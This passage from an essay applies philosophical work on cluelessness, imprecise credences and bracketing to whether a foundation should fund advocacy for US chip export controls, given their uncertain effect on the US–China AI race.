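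Complex cluelessness arises when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, which could matter more than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and they rest on different facts, so they aren't symmetrical. Greaves points out that no plausible principle makes two claims equally likely just because the arguments about them are inconclusive.

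Even simple cases rely on some version of the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, this principle gives contradictory answers, because the probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities, and someone ignorant of the outcome has no reason to prefer one list to another. If the list for the chip grant is "the race gets worse" and "the race gets better", the chance of harm is one half. If the list is that Beijing speeds up, cuts safety testing, retaliates elsewhere, carries on as before or proposes talks, the chance of a harmful reaction is three fifths.

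Greaves thinks a restricted principle still works for cases like the old lady's. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Yim's conclusion would not help the symmetry argument, which needs cancellation to work more widely than Greaves allows.

### Which kind race effects resemble

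One way to tell the two kinds apart is to swap the choices in a story and see whether it stays as believable. The story about the dictator does, but stories about the race do not. Suppose the foundation makes the grant, the think tank's report leads to tighter chip controls, and Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to hold their country down and push their companies to go faster. In the swapped version, the foundation refuses the grant, Washington leaves the rules alone, and Chinese officials reach the same conclusion because the rules didn't change. Few people would find the two versions equally likely.

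The hopeful scenarios are also asymmetrical. Tighter controls might give American developers more room to slow down by widening the American lead, but looser controls would hardly do so by narrowing it.

The evidence on the two sides also differs in kind. China restricted mineral exports soon after new American chip controls, the Party journal *Qiushi* blames the controls for a loss of trust, and in the race models more enmity usually means less safety. On the other side, a larger lead often makes the leader more careful in those models, and chip tracking could help to enforce an agreement. A journal's complaint and a model's result can't be compared on a common scale, so these race effects look like a case of complex cluelessness.

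Some of the project's effects on the race are of the simple kind. The think tank's briefing might make a congressional aide miss a train and never meet someone who would have become a great arms negotiator. Refusing the grant could just as easily cause such accidents, so the funder can ignore them. The symmetry argument is sound for these effects, but critics of chip controls are worried about different ones.

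Chappell (2026) argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that consequences we know nothing about are "simply silent", so we can act on the reasons we can see. This view is easy to confuse with symmetry. On his view, saving a child's life counts as one life saved, however little we know about the distant future. But he concedes that the matter is less straightforward when we can see conflicting considerations and are unsure how to weigh them, and we then have to make a judgement call. The known race effects conflict in this way, so even his view does not allow a funder to set them to zero without further thought.

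Chappell also suggests that actions that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. This is a sensible default for saving lives, and it would make the grant's race effect slightly better than zero. Chip controls may be an exception, however, because they help by depriving Chinese developers of compute, and China has more reason to react the more compute its developers lose.

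The funder can still make a decision. Greaves notes that many ordinary decisions have the same structure, such as whether to raise taxes, take a job or have children. Most people manage to make these decisions with incomplete guidance, usually without assuming that the effects they are unsure about cancel out.

### Why ignorance does not give zero

Suppose the chip grant directly cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points, or one in 10,000. Its race effect could be anything from a 0.030-point increase in risk to a 0.020-point decrease. These numbers are made up, but they reflect a common situation, in which the uncertainty about the race effect is larger than the direct benefit the funder can estimate.

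The symmetry argument sets the race effect to zero, so the net benefit is 0.010. Another funder, who also has no idea where in the range the truth lies, might take the midpoint. Counting cuts in risk as positive, the midpoint is

(−0.030 + 0.020) / 2 = −0.005,

which leaves a net benefit of 0.010 − 0.005 = 0.005. The grant is now worth half as much, although the second funder claims to know no more about China than the first.

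There is also an answer in between. A third funder might take the symmetry argument at its word and treat harm and benefit as equally likely, but spread the probability evenly over the possible sizes of each. The average harm is then 0.015 and the average benefit 0.010, so the expected race effect is

0.5 × (−0.015) + 0.5 × 0.010 = −0.0025.

| How the funder treats the race effect | Chance that the grant worsens the race | Expected race effect | Net benefit |
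|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and benefit are equally likely and equally large | 50% | 0 | 0.010 |
| Harm and benefit are equally likely, with sizes spread evenly | 50% | −0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Every value in the range is equally likely | 60% | −0.005 | 0.005 |

Not knowing whether an effect is harmful or beneficial does not make its expected value zero. Even if harm and benefit are equally likely, they cancel out only if they are also equally large, and not knowing the direction gives no reason to think they are.

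The midpoint is no better as a general rule, because it depends on where the range ends. If a new adviser persuaded the funder that the worst case was a rise of 0.060 points instead of 0.030, the midpoint would be −0.020. The grant would then raise risk by 0.010 points on balance, even if the new worst case was very unlikely. A funder who wants a single figure has to justify it with evidence about how likely each part of the range is.

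Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying of his own field that the more one learns about possible side effects, the closer the odds that one's actions do good come to 50%. Near-even odds are not enough to show that good and bad effects cancel out, because a grant that is 51% likely to help can still be harmful in expectation if the harm would be larger than the help.

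### What happens when a new consideration turns up

A defender of symmetry might concede that the known race effects don't cancel out and apply the argument only to effects that nobody has thought of yet. Anthony DiGiovanni objects to this version too. DiGiovanni's 2025 essay series discusses "unawareness", the fact that people have not thought of many consequences of their actions, or have only a vague idea of them. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a summary with the same title as Greaves's paper, names the philosopher William MacAskill and MIRI's Nate Soares among those who defend some form of cancellation. MacAskill discusses effects such as changing who is born over the coming thousands of years, which are close to Greaves's simple case.

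DiGiovanni argues that the symmetry breaks as soon as someone discovers a new consideration. Suppose the funder assumes that the undiscovered race effects of chip controls balance out, then learns that the controls may lead Chinese developers to move their training to places where American companies cannot monitor it. This is a new harm, but it is also evidence about the effects that remain undiscovered. The funder may have been overlooking harms in general, in which case it should expect to find more. Or it may have just found the most serious one, in which case the remaining effects are better than it thought. The undiscovered effects still balance only if these two inferences are exactly equal in strength, and there is no particular reason to think they are.

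The defender's best reply is that a belief can be right before new evidence arrives and change afterwards. The chance that a fair coin will land heads is 50% until somebody sees it land. Symmetry requires only that the funder cannot predict which way a discovery will move its estimate. If a discovery is equally likely to improve the estimate by 0.004 points or worsen it by 0.004 points, the expected change is

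0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × (−0.004) = 0.

If the funder could predict the direction, it should have changed its estimate already. Robi Rahman writes in a comment on DiGiovanni's summary that if new information shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result.

DiGiovanni answers that the information points in several directions and that the right overall correction is ambiguous, which is different from needing no correction. The calculation above assumes that each kind of discovery has a probability of 0.5. Long experience with coins supports that figure for a coin toss, but there is no comparable record for the undiscovered effects of chip controls.

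The reply shows that someone can consistently estimate zero and later change their mind, but not that zero was the right estimate. Even if zero is right for the undiscovered effects, the symmetry argument fails for the project as a whole. A funder who estimates the known race effects at −0.005 and the unknown ones at zero still gets a total of −0.005.

DiGiovanni draws a much stronger conclusion, that concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one action to another, because we understand the total consequences too poorly. One can reject symmetry without going that far. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, also thinks long-run effects are extremely unlikely to cancel neatly, but he believes people make better decisions if they commit to precise estimates anyway. A funder who follows Lewis would estimate the race effect as well as it can and add it to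 the direct benefit. The estimate might be close to zero, but it would be based on judgments about China and the United States rather than on an assumption that the effects cancel. Other approaches use imprecise credences, which represent a belief by many probability distributions instead of one, or bracketing, which sets aside the effects one is clueless about.

### Too small to matter

Another argument for ignoring race effects, which doesn't depend on symmetry, is that they are too small to matter. Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, makes this argument about the safety rules American lawmakers were then discussing. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million, and suggests that a large company might spend $25 million on similar tests. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to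 cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staffing, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1%, and he allows another 1% for later demands such as outside audits and chip tracking.

He assumes that the United States has ten times China's compute and could therefore train a model ten times bigger than China's best. With the full 2% added to the cost, it could still train one about

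10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8

times bigger. Alexander adds that the effect is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". Security rules would help to keep out Chinese spies, tracking would reduce chip smuggling, and an American example might strengthen people in China who want more attention to safety.

The argument that a race effect is too small to matter resembles the symmetry argument, but it depends on an estimate of the effect's size, which the symmetry argument is supposed to work without. If a funder knew that a race effect lay between −0.0003 and +0.0002, it could ignore the effect without knowing how likely each value was, because a net benefit of about 0.010 would change by at most 3%.

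Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, disputes that estimate. Besides the objection that rules slow companies down by much more than their direct cost, he argues that China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence could change quickly, since its government has often redirected money towards new strategic opportunities. He also lists five things on which the answer depends: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to align, how many developers share the lead, how much rules slow them down, and how soon China can catch up. With four possible levels for each, there are

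4⁵ = 1,024

possible worlds, and Krishnan thinks that Alexander is right in only some of them. If AI begins to improve itself while the two countries are nearly tied, for example, even a short delay could be decisive.

Counting possible worlds does not show how likely each one is, and Krishnan does not present his probabilities as accurate. His reply works better as a warning that a small direct effect does not guarantee a small overall effect. Alexander's 1–2% figure also applies to modest measures such as California's SB 53, which makes large developers disclose their safety policies. The speed limits on AI development that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would have a much larger direct effect, because they are meant to slow companies down.

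Alexander's argument is about whether safety rules would slow the United States down, not whether a project makes China race harder, so it cannot be used to dismiss the race effect of the chip grant. He also treats export controls as one of the largest influences on the balance of compute, and if they deprive China of that much compute, its leaders are likely to notice.

### Counterfactuals and responsibility

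Another defence is that others, such as the hawks, would have secured the chip controls anyway. Like any argument that the advocates had little influence, this reduces the direct benefit of their work as well as its effect on the race.

The defence is more useful when it is about China instead of other advocates. Alexander argues that China's government is determined to become self-sufficient and would build its own chip industry even if it could buy American chips freely. If so, the controls have sped up that industry less than critics think, while their direct benefit is unchanged. But evidence can support or undermine this claim about Chinese policy, so anyone who makes it can no longer say that the race effect is unknowable.

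Some defenders might instead accept that the grant will make the race worse but deny that the funder is responsible, because Chinese officials choose how to respond. If the funder expects a race effect of −0.020, it should expect the grant to raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.010 points on balance, yet by leaving out the race effect it would count the grant as a cut of 0.010 points. A foundation that aims to make catastrophe less likely would be working against that aim whoever was to blame, even though many moral views hold people less responsible for harm that others choose to do.

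This defence also weakens the funder's claim to credit for the direct benefit, because that benefit depends on American officials choosing to tighten the rules and developers choosing to spend the extra time on safety. If Beijing's choices do not count against the funder, it is hard to see why these should count in its favour. In the passage Schmied quotes, Karnofsky accepts that he has to live with the possibility that his overall impact will be negative, rather than excusing himself in this way.

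## Valuing a project by its clearer effects alone

A funder who accepts that race effects do not cancel out may still doubt that anyone can put a number on them. Some philosophers think the funder doesn't need a single number and can keep a range of estimates instead. A few of them have developed a theory for acting on the consequences one understands and setting the rest aside. The theory seems well suited to the chip grant, which has a fairly clear direct benefit and a disputed race effect.

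### A range of estimates instead of one

Imprecise credences represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set contains every distribution that the person's evidence does not rule out, and philosophers call these distributions admissible.

In the example, the grant directly cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points, and its race effect lies between a 0.030-point rise and a 0.020-point cut. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only these two extremes are possible, and let p be the chance of the bad one. The expected cut in risk is then

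0.010 − 0.030p + 0.020(1 − p) = 0.030 − 0.050p.

A funder with precise beliefs picks one value of p, such as 0.5, at which the grant cuts risk by 0.005 points. A funder who thinks the evidence allows any value from 0 to 1 gets a range, from a 0.020-point rise in risk to a 0.030-point cut.

Under the maximality rule, a common way to choose with such a range, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible distribution. Funding the grant has a higher expected value than declining if p is below 0.6 and a lower one if p is above 0.6, so neither option is better under the rule, and both are permitted. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) applies the rule to effective altruists' priorities and argues that many of their rankings conflict with reasonable assumptions about deep uncertainty.

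This is different from a tie. If funding and declining were exactly equal, as the symmetry argument would imply for a grant with no direct benefit, a tiny improvement to the grant would make funding better. Here, adding 0.001 points to the direct benefit only moves the range to between −0.019 and +0.031, so neither option is better under every distribution. Funding would be better under every distribution only if the direct benefit exceeded 0.030 points.

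The rule can still rank some projects. If two chip grants have the same race effect and direct benefits of 0.010 and 0.012 points, the one with the larger benefit is better whatever p is. A small grant for verification research that cut risk by 0.001 to 0.002 points would be better than doing nothing, but it would not be better than either chip grant, which would do far more good if p were low. A funder therefore cannot assume that a clearly good project is better than one that might be bad.

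An imprecise estimate can still support a decision. If evidence about China narrowed p to between 0.2 and 0.5, the grant would cut risk by 0.005 to 0.020 points, and funding it would be the better choice under the rule.

### Race dynamics in a model of AI safety work

In the 2025 essay series on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the ranges are too wide to judge almost any attempt to improve the long-term future. The main worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to. The model has four possible outcomes: AI systems with their own goals take over, benevolent humans stay in charge, malevolent humans stay in charge, or something else happens. The value of the research is how much it changes each outcome's probability, multiplied by how good that outcome is.

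In one pair of cases, the research makes an AI takeover 0.2 percentage points less likely. DiGiovanni values a takeover at 0.1, a benevolent human future at 0.6 and everything else at −0.2. If all the probability moves to the benevolent future, the research does good:

−0.002 × 0.1 + 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0010.

If four fifths of it moves to "everything else" instead, the research does harm:

−0.002 × 0.1 + 0.0004 × 0.6 − 0.0016 × 0.2 ≈ −0.0003.

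Race dynamics enter the model through that last category. DiGiovanni gives it a wide range because, for all a researcher knows, the biggest effect of control research is on an AI race that ends in a war with new weapons of mass destruction. Control research could affect the race even though it does not mention China or restrict anyone's chips, so a funder who rejects the chip grant because of its race effect cannot assume that technical research has none.

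DiGiovanni calls the model's inputs wild guesses. Small changes in them can turn the model's result from a benefit into a harm, but this does not show that the harmful combinations are likely enough to take seriously. A critic could accept the calculation and still think the ranges chosen for the inputs are unreasonable.

The series also briefly considers pushing for the United States to win the AI race. Even if this gave liberal democratic values more influence, DiGiovanni writes, a higher risk of misaligned AI could outweigh the gain. Another example in the series, which is not about the United States in particular, shows how a side effect can matter even when it is small. A project moves 10 points of probability from an AI takeover to a benevolent human future, and 1 point from an AI takeover to a malevolent one. The benevolent future is worth 70 to 75, the takeover 40 to 65 and the malevolent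 future 0 to 30. In the worst case, the project's value is

0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15.

The project's value is 3.4 in the best case and slightly negative in the worst. That worst case is enough to mean that the maximality rule does not favour the project.

### How much the worst case should count

Many people find that result too strict. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, and several of the 76 entries criticized the maximality rule.

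The entry *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who puts the chance that an AI pause would reduce existential risk at between 45% and 65%. The maximality rule permits this person to support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. Most of the range is above 50%, but the verdict depends only on whether the range includes probabilities on both sides of 50%, so it is the same as for someone who thinks the odds are exactly even.

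Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposes asking how strongly the evidence favours an option instead of whether it is better, yes or no. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. The chip grant's range has a midpoint of 0.005 and half its width is 0.025, while declining has a value of exactly zero, so the grant scores

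0.005 / 0.025 = 0.2.

Any project whose whole range is above zero scores more than 1. The project with a worst case of −0.15 and a best case of 3.4 scores about 0.92, which seems fairer than "no verdict".

The chip grant's score is much less secure. It would fall to −0.25 if a new adviser persuaded the funder that the worst race effect was a rise of 0.060 points instead of 0.030. Vinding replies that every rule depends on where the range ends, and that it is better for a verdict to change gradually than to jump when one extreme distribution is added to the set. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, doubts that the ends of the range are clear enough to support even a verdict that changes gradually. Clifton also objects that adding the same background consequences to two options can reverse their order under the midpoint rule. Vinding accepts this but points out that it can happen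 only where the maximality rule doesn't rank the options.

In the winning entry, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts imprecise credences and argues that people should avoid any option that is not best under at least one admissible distribution. Suppose one project does 100 units of good if China is already racing and none otherwise, another does 100 units if China is not racing and none otherwise, and a compromise does 40 units either way. The maximality rule permits all three if the funder only compares them in pairs. But tossing a coin between the two specialised projects gives an expected 50 units whatever the chance that China is racing, so the compromise is a poor choice.

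This argument counts against projects watered down to please everybody, but it does not settle whether to fund the chip grant. Funding is best if p is below 0.6 and declining is best if p is above 0.6, so both options pass the test. Clifton objects that being best under one distribution is weak support for an option, because it may be terrible under another. Thornley has also conceded that a simple test in the essay for identifying options to avoid does not work.

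Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had all defended the ideas the essays criticized.

### Bracketing

A funder might accept that it is clueless about a project's total effect and still think it should act on what it knows. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, turns this intuition into a theory.

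The main example used to explain bracketing is a donor choosing between a charity that gives out malaria nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The donor cannot tell which gift would be better for the whole future, because both affect population, economic growth and much else in unknown ways. But the nets clearly do more for the people the two charities help directly. Under bracketing, this gives the donor a reason to choose the nets, and cluelessness about the effects on everyone else does not override it. Bracketing is a different account of what one ought to do, not a rule of thumb for doing the most good in total, and it doesn't claim that the unknown effects add up to zero.

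The theory comes in two forms:

- **Bottom-up bracketing** considers each beneficiary separately. It sets aside everyone for whom neither option is clearly better, then adds up the effects on those who remain.
- **Top-down bracketing** considers groups. It looks for groups whose combined welfare is clearly higher under one option, and keeps those that nobody can enlarge without losing a clear answer. An option wins if these groups all favour it.

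### Who remains in the chip grant

The table below applies the theory to the people the chip grant might affect. Each figure is the change in a person's chance of surviving, in percentage points.

| Beneficiaries | Direct benefit | Race effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone whom an AI catastrophe would kill | +0.010 | −0.030 to +0.020 | −0.020 to +0.030 |
| People far from a war, if the race effect is mainly a risk of regional war | +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.005 | +0.004 to +0.015 |

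The top row describes the usual case. Extra safety work would save the same people whom a harder race would endanger, so it is unclear whether the grant is good or bad for each of them. Bottom-up bracketing sets them all aside. Top-down bracketing does no better, because adding together people who all face the same unclear prospect does not make the overall effect clearer.

Bracketing therefore does not let a funder ignore the race effect and keep the direct benefit. It excludes beneficiaries rather than causal pathways, so the direct benefit to those people is excluded too. DiGiovanni points out more generally that the theory does not tell people to focus on immediate effects, because someone may gain from those effects while it remains unclear whether they benefit overall.

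A few people would remain. The think tank's staff would get paid, and a job might be worth more to them than an added one-in-5,000 risk of death (0.020 percentage points). Some people with a large stake in Nvidia might clearly lose from tighter controls. Under bottom-up bracketing, the grant decision would then depend on weighing salaries against lost chip sales, a comparison no one in the dispute cares about. Under top-down bracketing, there might be groups on both sides and therefore no verdict.

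The bottom row of the table shows how the theory could support the grant for a better reason. Suppose the race effect is mainly a risk of war around Taiwan, while the direct benefit protects everyone from losing control of AI. The grant is then clearly good for people far from the war, so bottom-up bracketing supports it for their sake. Top-down bracketing also supports it, because the grant stays clearly good for a group with fewer than one person near the war for every five far away, and no group is clearly better off without it.

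Even this result should worry a funder, who would be paying for the grant on behalf of people in, say, Brazil, while setting aside whether it endangers most of the people in Taiwan. The result also depends on the race effect being almost entirely a regional war. If a harder race makes developers less careful, as most of the race models imply, people in Brazil are in danger too.

The theory's units can be regions of space and time instead of people, but this makes little difference here, because the extra safety and the extra rivalry would affect the same places in the same years. The regions with clear effects would mostly be those before any catastrophe, and these contain the salaries and the lost sales.

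### Dropping pathways instead

A funder could change the theory to leave out unclear pathways. Clifton had earlier suggested something similar, that if an action is better in one respect and we have no idea about its other effects, we have a reason to do it and no reason not to. For the chip grant, the direct benefit would be a reason to fund it, and its unclear effect on the race would give no reason either way.

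DiGiovanni objected that people can group effects in many ways, and that different groupings support different actions. A donor might say that giving malaria nets clearly saves lives and that its other effects are unclear. But the donor could also pick out a possible future with an enormous number of happy people, say that giving the nets makes that future less likely by raising the risk of extinction, and call all the other effects unclear.

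The chip grant has the same problem. Suppose the funder divides the race effect into the harm from a more hostile Beijing and the benefit of more careful American developers:

| Pathway | Effect on survival, in points |
|---|---|
| China's chip shortage leaves more time for safety work | +0.010 |
| Beijing becomes more hostile and races harder | −0.035 to −0.005 |
| A larger lead makes American developers more careful | +0.005 to +0.025 |

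Together, the last two rows give the same race effect as before, from −0.030 to +0.020. If the funder treats them as one pathway, it is unclear, so the funder drops it and the grant is worth funding. If the funder treats them as two, each is clear, so the funder drops nothing. The bottom-up total again runs from −0.020 to +0.030, which gives no verdict. Under the top-down method, the chip shortage and American care are clearly good together and Beijing's hostility is clearly bad, so that method gives no verdict either. Splitting the pathway has moved the grant from worth funding to undecided, although the funder has learned nothing new about the world.

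To avoid this, the funder needs a reason to prefer one grouping. The direct benefit and the race effect both depend on other people's choices, so that dependence can't be the reason. Grouping effects by the quality of the evidence would not reliably favor the grant, because China's retaliation through mineral exports is better documented than any gain in safety. Separating harm to people who will exist anyway from the loss of people who might never be born would not help either, because the direct benefit and the race effect each involve both.

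Grouping effects by person is the best candidate for a privileged grouping. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous competition entry, argues that altruistic reasons come from individuals, so it makes sense to ask how an action affects each person's whole life before adding anything up. This is a principled answer to DiGiovanni's objection. But grouping by person counts the direct benefit and the race effect in the same person's prospects, so it rules out the split the funder wanted.

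DiGiovanni had another doubt, which applies whether someone sets aside effects on certain people or effects through certain pathways. They still care about the effects they set aside, so their remaining reason to act may be weak. Impartial Partially replies that the same doubt would apply to ordinary risks. If an action saves a life and also has an exactly even chance of an enormous benefit or an equally enormous harm, most people would still think that saving the life is a strong reason to act. The reply is reasonable, but in that example we know that the odds are even, and the funder does not know this about the race effect.

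### Objections to bracketing

Bracketing can rank options in a circle. Clifton gives an example with three options and two beneficiaries. The table shows how much better the first option in each pair is:

| Comparison | Beneficiary 1 | Beneficiary 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 |
| B compared with C | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 |
| C compared with A | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 |

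Only beneficiary 1 has a clear stake in the choice between A and B, so A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C is clearly better than A for the two beneficiaries together, so C beats A. Someone with these preferences might pay to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up back with A and less money.

Kollin and colleagues reply that people should choose between whole plans instead of making one swap at a time, and should first rule out plans that leave them worse off in this way. For a single choice, they suggest ruling out option A only if some option B beats A and also beats everything A beats. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, this rule permits all three. Clifton acknowledges that their method for a series of choices is unfinished, because it fixes the relevant beneficiaries at the start and doesn't say how to respond to new information. This matters for a funder that makes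 grants every year while it learns about China.

Another objection applies only to the bottom-up form. Suppose that nobody has any idea how likely an event is, and that two options give three people the following amounts of welfare:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it does not | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
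| B, if it does not | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off with A. For the other two, the better option depends on which event occurs. Bottom-up bracketing therefore excludes them and ranks A above B, although B is certain to produce more total welfare. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because it evaluates all three people together and ranks B above A.

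*Impartial Partially* defends A on the ground that only person 1 could object. Mogensen is not sure. If we call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy", A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. The top-down form is safer for a foundation that wants fewer people to die in a catastrophe, because the bottom-up form could lead it to fund a project certain to increase deaths.

People who may never exist pose a further problem. Almost any action eventually changes who is born, as in Greaves's example of the old lady. Some happy people will exist only if the funder makes the grant, and others only if it declines. Top-down bracketing can build a group from each set, and one counts in favour of the grant while the other counts against it. Clifton thinks that using regions of space and time instead of people would avoid this, since a region can contain different people under each option, but he admits that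 regions don't seem to matter morally. Impartial Partially suggests that a person who would suffer gives us a reason not to create them, while a non-existent person has no welfare level to compare with a happy life. Michael St Jules, a commenter on that essay, proposes matching similar people across the possible futures and comparing how well they do.

Even without these problems, the theory would be an odd choice for someone defending an AI governance grant. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours neartermism, which prioritises helping people or animals soon, over longtermism, which prioritises the distant future. One reader objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive malaria nets, so setting aside the distant future doesn't remove the case for AI safety. DiGiovanni answered that it is unclear whether any particular project reduces that risk, and that the best animal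 welfare work would probably do more for the beneficiaries who remain. The chip grant is a good example of a project whose effect on the risk is unclear. Whether animal welfare work would do more depends on how soon a catastrophe might come and how much a grant can reduce the risk.

In the comments Aldred and Tremlett published, DiGiovanni doubts that the best-motivated forms of bracketing will guide action, even for malaria nets. Donating nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the overall balance is unclear.

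### Bracketing moral views

DiGiovanni also applied bracketing to moral views in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Each view combines a moral theory with rules for forming beliefs and making decisions. Suppose someone gives most weight to a view on which the total consequences of kicking a puppy are unclear, because the kick might affect whether humanity survives. That view permits both kicking the puppy and leaving it alone, and gives no reason to choose one over the other. The person can set it aside and follow the other views they take seriously, all of which forbid the kick.

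For the chip grant, the funder would set aside the view on which the total effect is unclear and consider its other views. If it gives some weight to acting on a best guess, and its best guess is that the grant would cut risk by 0.005 points, that is a reason to make the grant. A rule against exposing foreigners to danger without their consent might be a reason not to. If neither reason clearly outweighs the other, the funder may either make the grant or decline it.

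This form of bracketing explains how someone can be clueless about total consequences and still refuse to do obviously wrong things. It helps less with disputed policies, because the remaining views disagree about them. The result can also depend on how someone divides up their moral views. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an engineer who treats virtue ethics as a single view is permitted either to leak a safety problem to the press or to report it internally. If she divides her moral views more finely, only one of these options is permissible.

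DiGiovanni thinks the method probably favours near-term work, because the reasons for using precise guesses about the far future are weak. But DiGiovanni accepts that someone who gives those guesses more weight could reasonably conclude the opposite. A funder who sets aside the race effect on this basis would therefore be relying on its confidence in a particular moral view rather than on the method.

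### Rules a funder could use

A foundation has to decide on grant applications while philosophers still disagree about these questions. The simplest rule is to act on a single best guess. At p = 0.5 the grant cuts risk by 0.005 points, so the foundation funds it. Thornley would combine this with the maximality rule, using a best guess to choose among the options that remain permissible. Using best guesses lets a foundation compare unlike grants and stops staff from treating every uncertain effect as zero. But a single guess hides how sensitive the decision is to p. A change from 0.58 to 0.62 would reverse it, and nobody can estimate Beijing's reaction that precisely.

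The foundation could instead report the direct benefit as a single figure and the race effect separately as a range, with its staff's reasons for each. A board member who knows China well could then challenge the race estimate without redoing the rest. The foundation would still have to weigh the two effects to make a decision, though, and a busy reader may remember only the precise figure.

Separate reporting also makes it easier to notice when many grants depend on the same guess. Suppose the foundation makes 20 grants like this one and their effects add up. The total direct benefit is 0.200 points, and the combined race effect is anywhere from a 0.600-point rise in risk to a 0.400-point cut. All 20 grants depend on how China reacts to the same sort of policy, so errors in estimating the race effect would not average out. A foundation that looks at one grant at a time could miss this shared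 uncertainty.

A threshold turns the race effect into a question that people can argue about more easily. The grant does net harm if its expected race effect is worse than a 0.010-point rise in risk. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a Chinese sprint to AGI would add 10 points to the risk of catastrophe. If provoking a sprint is the only race effect, the grant does more harm than good once it raises the chance of a sprint by more than

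0.010 / 10 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. That sounds like a very low bar, but a single grant also has little chance of changing policy. If it has a 1% chance of bringing about a rule that cuts risk by 1 point, then the rule itself would have to raise the chance of a sprint by 10 percentage points to cancel its benefit. The grant's influence affects both sides equally, so the foundation can ask about the rule and leave the think tank out of it, except for any harm that the think tank's rhetoric does by itself.

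Evidence can help answer that question. China's public plans have not turned into a sprint after several rounds of American controls, which suggests that one more similar rule is unlikely to raise the chance by 10 points. A much harsher measure, or a law funding a state AGI project, would be more likely to pass the threshold. The answer is still a judgement, but it doesn't require estimating the whole race effect.

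A more cautious foundation could prefer projects that do well under several models of the race. Chip controls look good if China is already racing as fast as it can, or if a larger lead makes American developers more careful. They look bad if they provoke China into racing when it had been holding back, or into taking bigger risks out of frustration at being behind. A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful in all of these cases, although its benefit may be small. This preference makes the foundation less dependent on any one model being right, but it can lead it to choose only minor projects. The foundation also still needs to judge the models themselves, because several may share the same doubtful assumption, such as treating each country as a single player.

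The foundation could also pay to learn more before it decides. In the two-outcome example with p = 0.5, funding the grant now gives an expected cut in risk of 0.005 points. If the foundation could first find out which race effect was true, it would fund the grant only in the good case, for an expected cut of

0.5 × 0.030 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.015.

Perfect information would therefore be worth 0.010 points, as much as the grant's whole direct benefit. No study of Chinese policy could give certainty, and waiting for one could mean missing a brief chance to change a rule. But based on these figures, a foundation with many such grants should probably spend part of its budget on finding out how officials in Beijing react to them.
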